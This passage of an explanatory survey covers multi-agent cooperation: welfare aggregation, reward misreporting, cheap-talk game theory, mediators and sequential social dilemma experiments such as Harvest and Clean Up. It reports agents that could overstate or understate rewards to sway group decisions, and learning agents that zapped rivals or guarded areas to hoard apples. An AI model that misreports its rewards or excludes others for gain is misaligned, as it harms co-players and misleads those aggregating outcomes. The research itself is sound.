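Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. In this argument, a person judges a society without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. The value of that gamble is the average of everyone's utilities. But calculating the average already requires a common scale. Someone with an equal chance of being the row player or the column player still has to decide whether the column player's Stravinsky concert is worth 2 or 6.

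Pitis notes another assumption, that all agents and the group use the same probabilities. Two agents with different probabilities may both want to make a bet because each expects to win, although only one can.

### Agents that discount at different rates

Harsanyi's theorem is about preferences over whole futures. An agent that acts step by step also has to stick to its plan, which is a problem when the returns have different discount factors. Pitis gives the example of an agent with two objectives, work and play. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives a value of 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing one day and then always working, 3.18 for playing two days first, and 1.00 for always playing. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation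 again favors playing for one day first, so the agent keeps putting off work and ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Using fixed weights can make a group's decisions inconsistent over time when its agents have different discount factors. Suppose the group's score today is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Each return is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step on, so today's score weights the agents' future returns by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If the group uses w₁ and w₂ again tomorrow, its decision is guaranteed to agree with today's plan only if the two pairs of weights have the same ratio, which requires γ₁ = γ₂. Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem. When discount factors may differ, no group preference that depends only on the current state and what may follow can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, give every agent some influence and stay consistent over time. A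 reward based only on the current state and action therefore cannot represent such a group.

Multiplying each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor after every step solves this problem. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Starting work is then worth 2.70, compared with 2.68 for playing another day, so the agent starts work as planned. This method requires the agent to remember one extra number for each objective.

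Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give an example with two people. Alice and Bob own a hotel that pays each of them $3 million a year. In any year they can renovate it, which costs each of them $1 million and that year's income, and raises their income to $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their discounted returns, in millions of dollars, are:

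| When they renovate | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Renovating costs each owner 4 in the year it happens, including lost income, and brings in 3 more every year after that. The later gains are worth 6 to Alice but only 1.5 to Bob, so compared with never renovating, renovating at once leaves Alice 2 better off and Bob 2.5 worse off. Each year of waiting shrinks Alice's benefit by a third and Bob's loss by two thirds. Alice's benefit exceeds Bob's loss by the most if they wait two years, although Alice would prefer to renovate at once and Bob would prefer not to renovate at all.

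The manager needs memory to carry out this plan, because the hotel is in the same state in the third year as in the first. A manager who gave the owners equal weight and redid the calculation every January would always decide to wait two more years and so never renovate, for a total of 13.50. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year does slightly better, with an expected total of 13.67. Under Pitis's rule, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4. Renovating now is better than waiting another year once the ratio passes 2.5, which happens after two years.

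Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best joint plan needs to remember at most the number of steps so far. A computer can find such a plan efficiently if the discount factors are not too close together. Finding the best plan that uses no memory is harder (NP-hard), so insisting on these simpler plans lowers welfare without saving computation.

Because the weights change, Alice's weight is 1,024 times Bob's after ten years, so the patient partner decides nearly everything. Pitis also objects that consistency over time ties later decision-makers to the preferences of the first one. Pitis proposes moving the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step, which gives up a little consistency. The problem does not arise in most experiments with learning agents, because the experimenter gives every agent the same discount factor.

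### Why a minimum or a product is hard to pay out step by step

An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. Unlike the minimum or product of the agents' returns, a weighted sum fits this format if all agents discount at the same rate, because the reward at each step can be the weighted sum of the agents' rewards at that step.

Suppose a machine hands out one apple at each of two steps, either to agent 1 or to agent 2. Both the minimum and the product of the agents' totals are 1 if each agent gets an apple, and 0 if one agent gets both. The reward at the second step must therefore be higher for giving the apple to the agent that did not get the first one, so it has to depend on what happened at the first step.

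Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove in general that if an ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining returns, then a weighted sum of the individual rewards does too. No ordinary reward reproduces the ranking given by the minimum return unless one agent's return is never higher than anyone else's, in which case only that agent matters. Matching the ranking of all policies is a strict requirement. If the reward only has to make one particular policy optimal, a designer can reward each action that policy would take, but must then know the best policy in advance. Skalse and Abate prefer the strict requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly.

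Giving the agent a record of the returns so far solves the problem in principle. Fan and colleagues' learning method uses such a record to choose each action by its effect on the final score. But the computation can be very hard. Suppose each state is an item and each action gives it to one of several people. A policy is then a way of dividing up the items, and it is NP-hard to get the product of the people's totals within a certain constant factor of the best possible.

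The objective also has two versions, the product of expected returns and the expected product of actual returns. For a single evening at a concert, the fair coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. But whichever way the coin lands, the product of the actual payoffs is 4, no better than choosing a concert outright. Fan and colleagues aim for the expected product, because otherwise a policy could count as fair while being unfair every time anyone used it. If the players go to a concert every week, they can take turns choosing, so that their actual payoffs average 3 and 1.5, and the product of those averages is 4.5.

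*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses the product of expected returns, written as a sum of logarithms. When an agent updates its policy, it divides each agent's expected benefit by that agent's expected return over the whole game. A unit of reward for an agent that expects a return of 1 therefore counts ten times as much as a unit for one that expects 10. These weights change as the agents learn, so no fixed reward for each step could replace them. The method also needs every return to be positive, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

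### Reporting inequality beside the sum

Many researchers train agents on the sum because it is easy to optimise, then separately check how evenly the returns are spread. The most common measure is the Gini coefficient. Xu and colleagues calculate it by summing the absolute differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and dividing by twice the number of agents times the total. The coefficient is 0 when all agents have the same amount and, with the seven agents in their experiments, 6/7 (about 0.86) when one agent has everything.

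Neither the sum nor the Gini coefficient is enough alone. The sum is the same whether seven agents have ten apples each or one agent has all seventy, and the Gini coefficient is 0 whenever every agent has the same number, whether that is ten or one. The Gini coefficient also depends on the units in which each agent's rewards are measured. In the concert game, it is 0.3 for Bach and 0 for Stravinsky, but tripling the column player's rewards changes it to 0.07 for Bach and 0.25 for Stravinsky, so Bach becomes the more equal concert. Counting apples avoids this problem only if an apple is worth the same to every agent, which is not true of the red berries in the game of Köster and colleagues.

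Researchers can also make the objective account for inequality. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions several proposals to select policies by generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the agents by return and gives the largest weights to those with the lowest returns. With two agents, a weight of 1/2 on the lower return ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum, and a weight of 1 ranks them by the lower return alone. In the original concert game, Stravinsky ranks above Bach when this weight exceeds 2/3.

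### Hidden and misreported rewards

All of these rules require knowing the agents' rewards. If the agents or their owners report them, they may have a reason to lie. Under the utilitarian rule, an agent can gain by overstating its rewards. For example, the column player can move the group to Stravinsky by tripling every number it reports. Under the egalitarian rule, an agent can gain by understating its rewards. If the row player divides every number by 4, the reported rewards become 1 and 1 for Bach and 0.5 and 2 for Stravinsky, so the rule chooses Bach. Multiplying or dividing all of an agent's numbers by the same factor doesn't affect the Nash rule's choice, but changing a single number can. If the column player claims that Bach is worth 0 instead of 1, the rule chooses Stravinsky every time, and the column player actually gets 2 instead of 1.5.

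The alternative is to infer rewards from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even for a single agent, many different rewards explain the same behaviour. With several agents, it is also unclear whom each agent is trying to help. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. λ is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one.

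This distinction matters when adding up rewards. Suppose the column player cares about the row player's reward as much as their own. The column player's total reward is then 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky. Adding both players' total rewards counts the row player's enjoyment of the music twice and the column player's only once, so the kinder player has less influence.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can separate agents' two motives by watching them in different groups. If each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can recover each agent's λ exactly and its own reward up to a constant. One more agent than the game needs is enough to form such groups. In randomly generated three-player games, their best method had an error in λ of 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with data from only one, on a scale where random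 guessing scores 1.

They also simulated a kitchen with mildly spiteful cooks and used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner with any chosen λ. With their method, raising the partner's λ reliably helped the cook working beside it. Raising λ did not help the cook, and sometimes hurt, when the partner was built with an older method that used data from only one group.

The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards, feel the same about everyone and make mistakes in a particular random pattern. It also assumes that all agents are equally prone to mistakes, which gives the method a common scale. An agent that chooses the better action more consistently then appears to have more at stake. But an agent with tripled rewards and a correspondingly greater proneness to mistakes would behave identically, so here too the comparison between agents comes from an assumption rather than their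 behaviour.

### When the designer sets the scale

In most experiments with learning agents, one person writes all the reward functions, so the units are known. If a company runs a fleet of delivery robots and rewards each in euros of profit, one unit means the same for every robot. Tripling one robot's reward would then be either a mistake or a deliberate choice to give that robot more weight. Bahmani and colleagues point out that a designer can build such weights into the rewards. Du and colleagues describe a line of research in which agents keep their rewards private and work together to raise the average. Averaging the rewards makes sense if someone fixed the units beforehand.

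The reply works when all the agents serve a single purpose and the reward measures the same thing for each of them. Even then, the designer has to choose between the sum, the minimum and the product. Adjusting the weights also doesn't always produce an even outcome. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose learning agent neglects some areas. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the agent starts to neglect other areas instead. In the concert game, too, taking turns never scores higher than the better of the two concerts, whatever the weight on the column player's reward.

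If the agents act for different people or companies, no single designer has the authority to set the scale of the rewards. Each owner can choose defensible units and a defensible welfare function, and the agents may then pursue incompatible ideas of a fair outcome. Researchers have tested this problem by pairing agents trained on different welfare functions. The owners could instead agree on an objective beforehand, for instance by a vote, an approach tried in some experiments with people. They would then need a voting rule, and voters may misstate their preferences just as agents may misreport their rewards.

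## Theory of what talk can change

Agents with different rewards may have a reason to mislead one another, and a listener that knows this has a reason to ignore what it hears. Game theorists study when messages can still make a difference by adding a stage to an ordinary game in which players send messages before they act. A policy then needs a rule for what to say and a rule for what to do after each message the player might hear. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they affect payoffs only by changing what players do.

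### Messages that everybody ignores

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks both equally likely. Sally's payoff comes first:

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco believes Sally, she has no reason to lie. She gets the right job, and the average payoffs are 1.5 for Sally and 2 for Rayco. But in another equilibrium, Rayco ignores her. Sally then gains nothing by telling the truth, so she may talk at random. If she does, her words carry no information and Rayco is right to ignore them. Rayco always offers the undemanding job, and the average payoffs fall to 0.5 for Sally and 1.5 for Rayco.

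Economists call an equilibrium in which players ignore all messages a babbling equilibrium. Every game with cheap talk has one, because any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players ignore the messages. Garrido-Merchán points out that learning agents that stop using their message channel may have converged correctly, in which case a larger channel would not help.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in Sally's case. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents that invent their own code lack this starting point. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and it would work just as well if Rayco understood the code. Agents from separate training runs may therefore end up with codes that do not match.

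If the demanding job paid better, so that Sally got 2 from it even with low ability, she would claim high ability in either case, and Rayco would learn nothing from her claim.

Honest talk can also hurt the speaker. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she keeps this to herself, Rayco hires her as a manager and each gets a payoff of 3. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for the right task at a lower salary, so she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. Telling raises the total payoff from 6 to 7, but Sally does better by keeping quiet.

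### A sender with a bias

Many cases lie between full agreement and outright conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a game in which a sender knows a number θ, and a receiver who doesn't know it chooses an action y that affects them both. In the standard example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver loses (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to be higher than θ by b, the sender's bias.

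Exact reports are unreliable because the sender gains by exaggerating. Suppose b is 0.05 and the receiver takes each number at face value. A sender who sees 0.30 would report 0.35. If the receiver subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, the sender would report 0.40, and so on. Vague messages avoid this problem by ruling out small exaggerations. Suppose the sender can only say "low" (0 to 0.13), "middle" (0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (0.47 to 1), and the receiver chooses the midpoint of the range. A sender who sees 0.30 would like an action of 0.35. "Middle" leads to 0.30 and "high" leads to 0.73, so the sender does better by truthfully saying "middle".

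The sender must be indifferent between two neighboring messages at the boundary between their ranges. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives from this condition that each range is 4b longer than the one before. The lengths of all N ranges must add up to 1, so if the first has length L, then NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. L can only be positive if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, which limits the number of ranges. The last three columns of the table give average losses.

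| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if the receiver knew θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

With a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information about θ. The sender, too, would be better off if the receiver knew θ.

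In this example, no design of the agents can exceed the bound, which Garrido-Merchán calls a hard limit, but the bound depends on θ varying continuously. Wolitzky shows that a sender who cannot shade the truth "just a bit" may report it in full. Suppose θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 0.1. A sender who sees 1/4 wants an action of 0.35. Reporting 1/4 leads to an action of 0.25, which is 0.10 away, while reporting 1/2 leads to an action of 0.50, which is 0.15 away. The sender therefore prefers to tell the truth, and the same is true for the other three values.

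The bound also assumes there is only one thing to talk about. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, a buyer will take at most one, and the seller cares only about making a sale. Praise for either good would be worthless, but the seller can honestly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also helps the buyer. The result may be fragile, since a seller who earned slightly more on one good would be tempted to recommend it even when it was worse.

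With a bias of 0.05, equilibria with one range and with two also exist, although both players prefer three. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) describes a test that can rule out the less informative ones. An equilibrium fails if a sender who sees θ = 0 would rather prove it and get an action of 0. This sender wants an action of 0.05, so 0 is better than the 0.5 that results from one range (babbling) or the 0.2 from two, but worse than the 0.07 from three. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) proved that players who repeatedly best-respond to each other also arrive at the most informative equilibrium, under certain conditions. The proof requires a regularity condition, and it requires that higher values of θ never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions, an ordering that agents inventing a code from nothing don't start with.

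All this concerns a single message. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that a long conversation can achieve more, even if only one side has private information.

### Announcing a plan

Both players know all the payoffs in the three tables from the first section, so the only thing left for them to talk about is what they intend to do.

Talk cannot change the best reply in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whether or not the other player keeps a promise to cooperate. Each player gains if the other cooperates, so a player who intends to defect would make the same promise as one who intends to cooperate.

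In Bach or Stravinsky, a single announcement can be enough for the players to coordinate. If only the row player can speak and says "Bach", the column player gets 1 by choosing Bach too and 0 otherwise. The row player has no reason to mislead, because both get nothing unless they meet. But the speaker gets the concert they prefer, and if both speak at once, each may name their own favourite.

The players can also toss a coin by talking, as *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) describes. Each picks 1 or 2 at random, and they say their numbers at the same time so that neither can choose the result after hearing the other's number. If the sum is even they go to Bach, and if it is odd they go to Stravinsky. Choosing a number on purpose gains a player nothing, because the other's random number still makes the sum even half the time. Once they know the sum, both want to follow it,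 and both do better on average than if they randomise separately. They could set different odds by using more numbers, but they would then have to agree on which odds are fair, which again means choosing between welfare functions.

### The dispute over the stag hunt

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that saying "I will hunt stag" in the stag hunt conveys nothing about the speaker's own plan, because every hunter wants the other to choose stag. If the listener believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets 5 by doing the same and only 3 by hunting hares. But a speaker who plans to hunt hares would say it too, since they get 3 if the listener hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hares. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), this argument persuaded John Harsanyi to stop assuming that players favour the equilibrium that is better for both, and to consider only which one is less risky.

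Joseph Farrell replied that it depends on whether the speaker decides before or after speaking. A hunter who has already settled on hares will say "stag", just as Aumann argued. A hunter who speaks first still has to decide, and should hunt stag if the listener will probably react to the message by hunting stag. Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would lead to the better equilibrium anyway. Charness considers both views consistent, since they rest on different beliefs about whether listeners will trust the message. In Charness's experiments with people, the order of speaking and deciding seemed to matter.

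How much the players need to trust each other to choose stag depends on the payoffs. In this stag hunt, stag is the better choice if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 1/3, so even a half-believed announcement could be enough. In Aumann's own example, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Stag is then the better choice only if the probability exceeds 7/8, so a small doubt is enough to make hare better.

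Aumann's objection does not apply if hares are worth the same whatever the other hunter does, as in the version that Garrido-Merchán analysed, because a hare hunter then gains nothing by lying.

### What a mediator adds

When two players talk openly and understand each other perfectly, each has heard everything the other has by the time they act. Their actions must then form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so talk can only help them choose one, perhaps by lottery. A mediator can do more by telling each player something different. Blume uses this version of Chicken:

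| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Straight | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

With open talk, the best result that treats both players equally is a coin toss over who swerves, which gives each an average of 3.5. A mediator can improve on this by picking one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and telling each player only their own part. A player who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, and gets 5 by going straight but only 4 by swerving. A player who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to do either, so swerving is worth 3 on average and going straight 2.5. Both players therefore obey, and each gets an average of 3.67.

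This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which players who learn only their own recommended action do best to follow it. This condition is stricter than the one for the coarse correlated equilibria of no-regret learners, because players can still change their minds after hearing the recommendation. If the mediator recommends with probability 1/2 that both swerve, each player gets 3.75, the most this kind of mediator can give both. If it recommended this more often, a player told to swerve would do better by going straight. In the prisoner's dilemma a mediator cannot get players to cooperate, because defecting is better whatever the recommendation.

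A mediator can also collect players' private information before advising them. Players then need a reason both to report truthfully and to follow the advice.

Larger groups may not need a mediator. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that players can get the same results as with a mediator by talking among themselves if there are more than three times as many players as could conspire together, or more than four times as many if messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. If players can only cheat alone, four players are enough when messages arrive promptly. The method relies on some players exchanging messages that others in the group can't see, which is impossible with only two players. Blume mentions earlier work in which two players overcome this problem by using limits on each other's computing power.

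Misunderstanding can also replace the mediator. In Blume's example, Pam is a doctor and Leo is a lawyer. They hold a lottery by sending each other messages in their own jargon, which the other understands with probability 2/3. Players who understand follow the lottery, and those who don't understand swerve. The three cells without a crash then come up equally often, as they do with the mediator. This works only because neither player knows whether the other has understood.

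### Making promises worth keeping

Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium without talk, but talk can help agents choose between equilibria. The two agents who defected forever because their expectations clashed could have avoided this by comparing those expectations beforehand. They would still disagree about which arrangement to adopt, because one agent earns more under the uneven one.

Reputation can substitute for repeated play when partners meet only once. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in every round, and each pair promises to cooperate. Breaking the promise once earns the agent 5 instead of 3 in that round. With probability s, all later partners learn of it and defect, so the agent gets 1 per round instead of 3. With discount factor γ, keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if s is at least (1 − γ)/γ. The required chance of exposure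 is one in nine at γ = 0.9 and two in three at γ = 0.6.

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. A smaller fine can turn the game into Chicken. With a fine of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator gives 3.5 instead of 3, but mutual defection gives each player −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating alone. The contract should take effect only if both players accept it, since a player bound to cooperate alone gets 0. If both accept, each gets 3 instead of 1.

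In Bach or Stravinsky, the player who commits first has the advantage. The row player can secure Bach by buying a ticket that both players know is non-refundable. If both players buy tickets to their favourite concerts at the same time, both get nothing.

Senders can also gain by committing in advance to how they will report. In Crawford and Sobel's example with a bias of 0.05, committing to report θ exactly would cut the sender's average loss from 0.018 to 0.0025 and the receiver's to zero. But the benefit may go to only one side. Garrido-Merchán describes a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, in a court where 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who wants convictions would call everyone guilty, so the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone. Suppose the prosecutor can commit to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven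 of the innocent ones. Half of those flagged are then guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged, or 60% of all defendants. The judge is still wrong in 30% of cases, the same as when acquitting everyone.

### Populations that copy success

In evolutionary models, members of a population copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating what to play. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025), pairs of agents can signal that they intend to cooperate before playing a donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + r, and the cooperator gets −r, where r is the cost divided by the benefit minus the cost.

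The model has four strategies. Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate, and unconditional defectors stay silent and defect. Conditional cooperators signal but cooperate only with others that signal. Liars signal and then defect. Conditional cooperators and liars also incur a "reasoning cost" in every game.

When any agent can meet any other, talk sustains cooperation only if payoff differences have little influence on whom agents copy. The results change on a 200 by 200 grid, where agents play with and copy only their four neighbours. Cooperators can then form clusters in which they mostly meet each other.

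*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) adds the four strategies that the first model left out. Cooperation on the grid becomes more robust, remaining high up to an r of about 0.3 and a reasoning cost of about 0.25. One of the new strategies stays silent, defects against agents that signal and cooperates with silent ones. When r is 0.02 and the reasoning cost is moderate, this strategy is part of a cycle. Conditional cooperators invade areas of unconditional defectors, and unconditional cooperators then replace them because they avoid the reasoning cost. The silent strategy exploits the unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors in turn exploit the silent strategy.

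The grid accounts for part of this. When the reasoning cost is so high that nobody responds to signals any more, unconditional cooperators still survive at r = 0.02 but die out at r = 0.2, so signals do make a difference at the higher value. At r = 0.2, cooperation is low when the reasoning cost is 0.1, because liars thrive, and recovers at 0.18, where the cost is too high for lying to be worthwhile.

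Two assumptions make cooperation easier in these models. First, liars bear the reasoning cost even though they defect against everyone, while silent defectors do not. Second, the dilemmas are mild, since an r of 0.2 means that the benefit is six times the cost. On the same scale, the prisoner's dilemma in the first section has a greed of 1 and a fear of 0.5, both well above the 0.3 at which cooperation breaks down.

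In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents occasionally switched to a random strategy instead of copying a neighbour. Cooperation peaked at about one random switch per thousand updates on grids and two other kinds of network in which agents had about four neighbours. With fewer switches, the population stayed stuck in defection for long periods, and with more, clusters of cooperators broke up before they could grow. Random switching barely helped when any agent could meet any other. It reduced cooperation in networks with a few highly connected agents, where cooperation was nearly complete without it.

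## Simulations in which each agent learns from its own reward

In a game defined by a payoff table, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but in a simulated world it first has to learn how to move, where apples grow and what its co-players tend to do. The researcher then has to decide whether the behaviour it has learned counts as cooperation.

### Building and checking a sequential social dilemma

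Leibo and colleagues test whether a game is a sequential social dilemma by measuring how agents behave in it. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and either can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Firing itself earns no reward. The researchers class policies that rarely fire as cooperative and policies that often fire as defecting. Cooperativeness is a matter of degree, so they have to choose the cut-offs. They then pair policies in each combination of the two kinds, run whole episodes and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if this table satisfies the inequalities that define a social dilemma in a matrix game.

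Such a table becomes unwieldy with more than two agents. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram instead. The horizontal axis shows how many of an agent's co-players cooperate. One line shows the agent's return if it cooperates, and another shows its return if it defects.

A simple public-good game shows how to read one. Five agents each hold a token worth 1 and can put it into a pool, which triples in value and is split equally among all five. The payoffs, relative to keeping the token and getting nothing from the pool, are:

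| Co-players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contributes | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Agent keeps its token | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

An agent always earns 0.4 more by defecting (lower row) than by contributing. When no one else contributes, the motive to defect is fear, because a lone contributor loses out. When everyone else contributes, the motive is greed. Yet each agent gets 2.0 if all contribute and 0 if none do. Hughes and colleagues use these comparisons to extend the conditions for a two-player social dilemma to larger groups. They leave out the condition that mutual cooperation must pay more than taking turns to defect, so the group may do best with a few defectors.

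The payoffs in a simulated world have to come from trained policies. Hughes and colleagues obtained these policies by altering the game, for example by making some agents unable to do the cooperative task. In *SocialJax*, a set of nine test games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead trained cooperators on a shared reward and defectors on individual rewards, then ran them together in mixed groups for 30 episodes.

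Such a diagram compares only the two kinds of policy used to make it. In the Coin Game, each of two agents has its own colour of coin. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Guo and colleagues found that an agent facing a cooperator did better by cooperating, even though taking the other's coins as well should earn it more. Perhaps their trained defectors were just less efficient at collecting coins. If so, better training could change the motive for defecting from fear of being exploited to greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

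### Harvest and Clean Up

Researchers have used two games more than most. One is Harvest, a commons dilemma in which agents are tempted to use up a shared resource. Agents collect apples worth 1 each, and a picked apple grows back faster when more apples are nearby. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the chance of regrowth per step is 2.5% with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and zero with none. An apple therefore takes 40 steps on average to grow back with three or more apples nearby, and 1,000 steps with only one. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 but ends that patch's supply for everyone until the next episode.

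Clean Up is a public-good dilemma, in which someone has to give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Apples in an orchard grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. An agent can't pick apples while it cleans the river, but the agents that stay in the orchard can pick the apples that grow because of its work.

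The diagrams by Guo and colleagues show that the reason to defect is fear in Harvest and greed in Clean Up. In Harvest without internal walls, an agent earns the most by holding back if everyone else does, but a single defector strips the patches and severely lowers everyone else's return. In Clean Up, at least three agents must clean before any apples grow, and once enough agents are cleaning, another earns more by not helping. Trust alone could therefore be enough for cooperation in Harvest, as it is in the stag hunt, but not in Clean Up.

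### The first results

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Gathering for 40 million steps. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for a long time, and to fire less when apples were plentiful. Most of the social dilemmas in the resulting payoff tables were prisoner's dilemmas.

The second game, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves more if both are near the prey when one catches it. It also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of Chicken. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, defecting is the harder skill, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack the harder skill is hunting together. A payoff table cannot represent this difference. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards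 more weight, defected more in both games, although a higher discount factor makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival helps only later, when there are more apples to collect.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied the game on which Harvest is based. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, the agents were clumsy for about 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at collecting and used up the apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

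From about episode 1,500 the group's performance recovered, eventually to slightly above its starting level. The agents had a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, and they learned to use it on one another rather than to limit their own harvesting. With fewer agents in the field at any time, the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

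In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent drove the others out of part of the map, harvested there without exhausting it, and earned more than they did. When all agents had beams and the map had walled areas with a single entrance, whichever agent first learned to guard an area could take most of the reward for a long time. A high total return in a commons game may therefore come from some agents excluding others, which is one reason to report equality as well.

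Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for agents with and without the beam. By episode 3,000, an agent did better with the beam regardless of how many others had it, so in equilibrium all twelve agents had it. The group's total reward was highest when seven agents did not have it.

A year later, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Harvest and Clean Up with a newer learning method. The agents could fine each other, but those that learned only from their own rewards still failed to reach a good outcome in either game.

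### Current agents on individual rewards

*SocialJax* speeds up training by running its games at least 50 times as fast as *Melting Pot 2.0* on the same machine. Its agents learn with independent PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Outcomes for agents trained on individual rewards have changed little, however. The table gives the mean returns that Guo and colleagues report for seven of the games.

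| Game | How an agent defects | Diagram shows mainly | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Leaves the cleaning to others | Greed | 0 |
| Harvest, open map | Picks the last apples in a patch | Fear | 67 |
| Coin Game | Takes the other agent's coins | Fear | 39 |
| Gift Refinement | Keeps tokens that would triple in number as gifts | Fear | 105 |
| Mushrooms | Eats the kind that rewards only the eater | Fear | 232 |
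| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | Collects "defect" tokens | Greed | 144 |
| Coop Mining | Mines iron alone instead of gold with others | Greed | 446 |

For comparison, agents trained on a shared reward reached 420 in Harvest, 970 in Clean Up and 726 in Coop Mining. Selfish learning therefore fails completely in Clean Up but gets more than half of the shared-reward return in Coop Mining, where an agent that helps to mine gold immediately earns 8. In Clean Up, the first agent to try cleaning gets nothing for it unless at least two others happen to clean as well, and even then the apples grow later and in another place. Greed and fear do not explain this difference, since both games show mainly greed. How soon an agent sees a reward for cooperating may matter as much as the payoffs.

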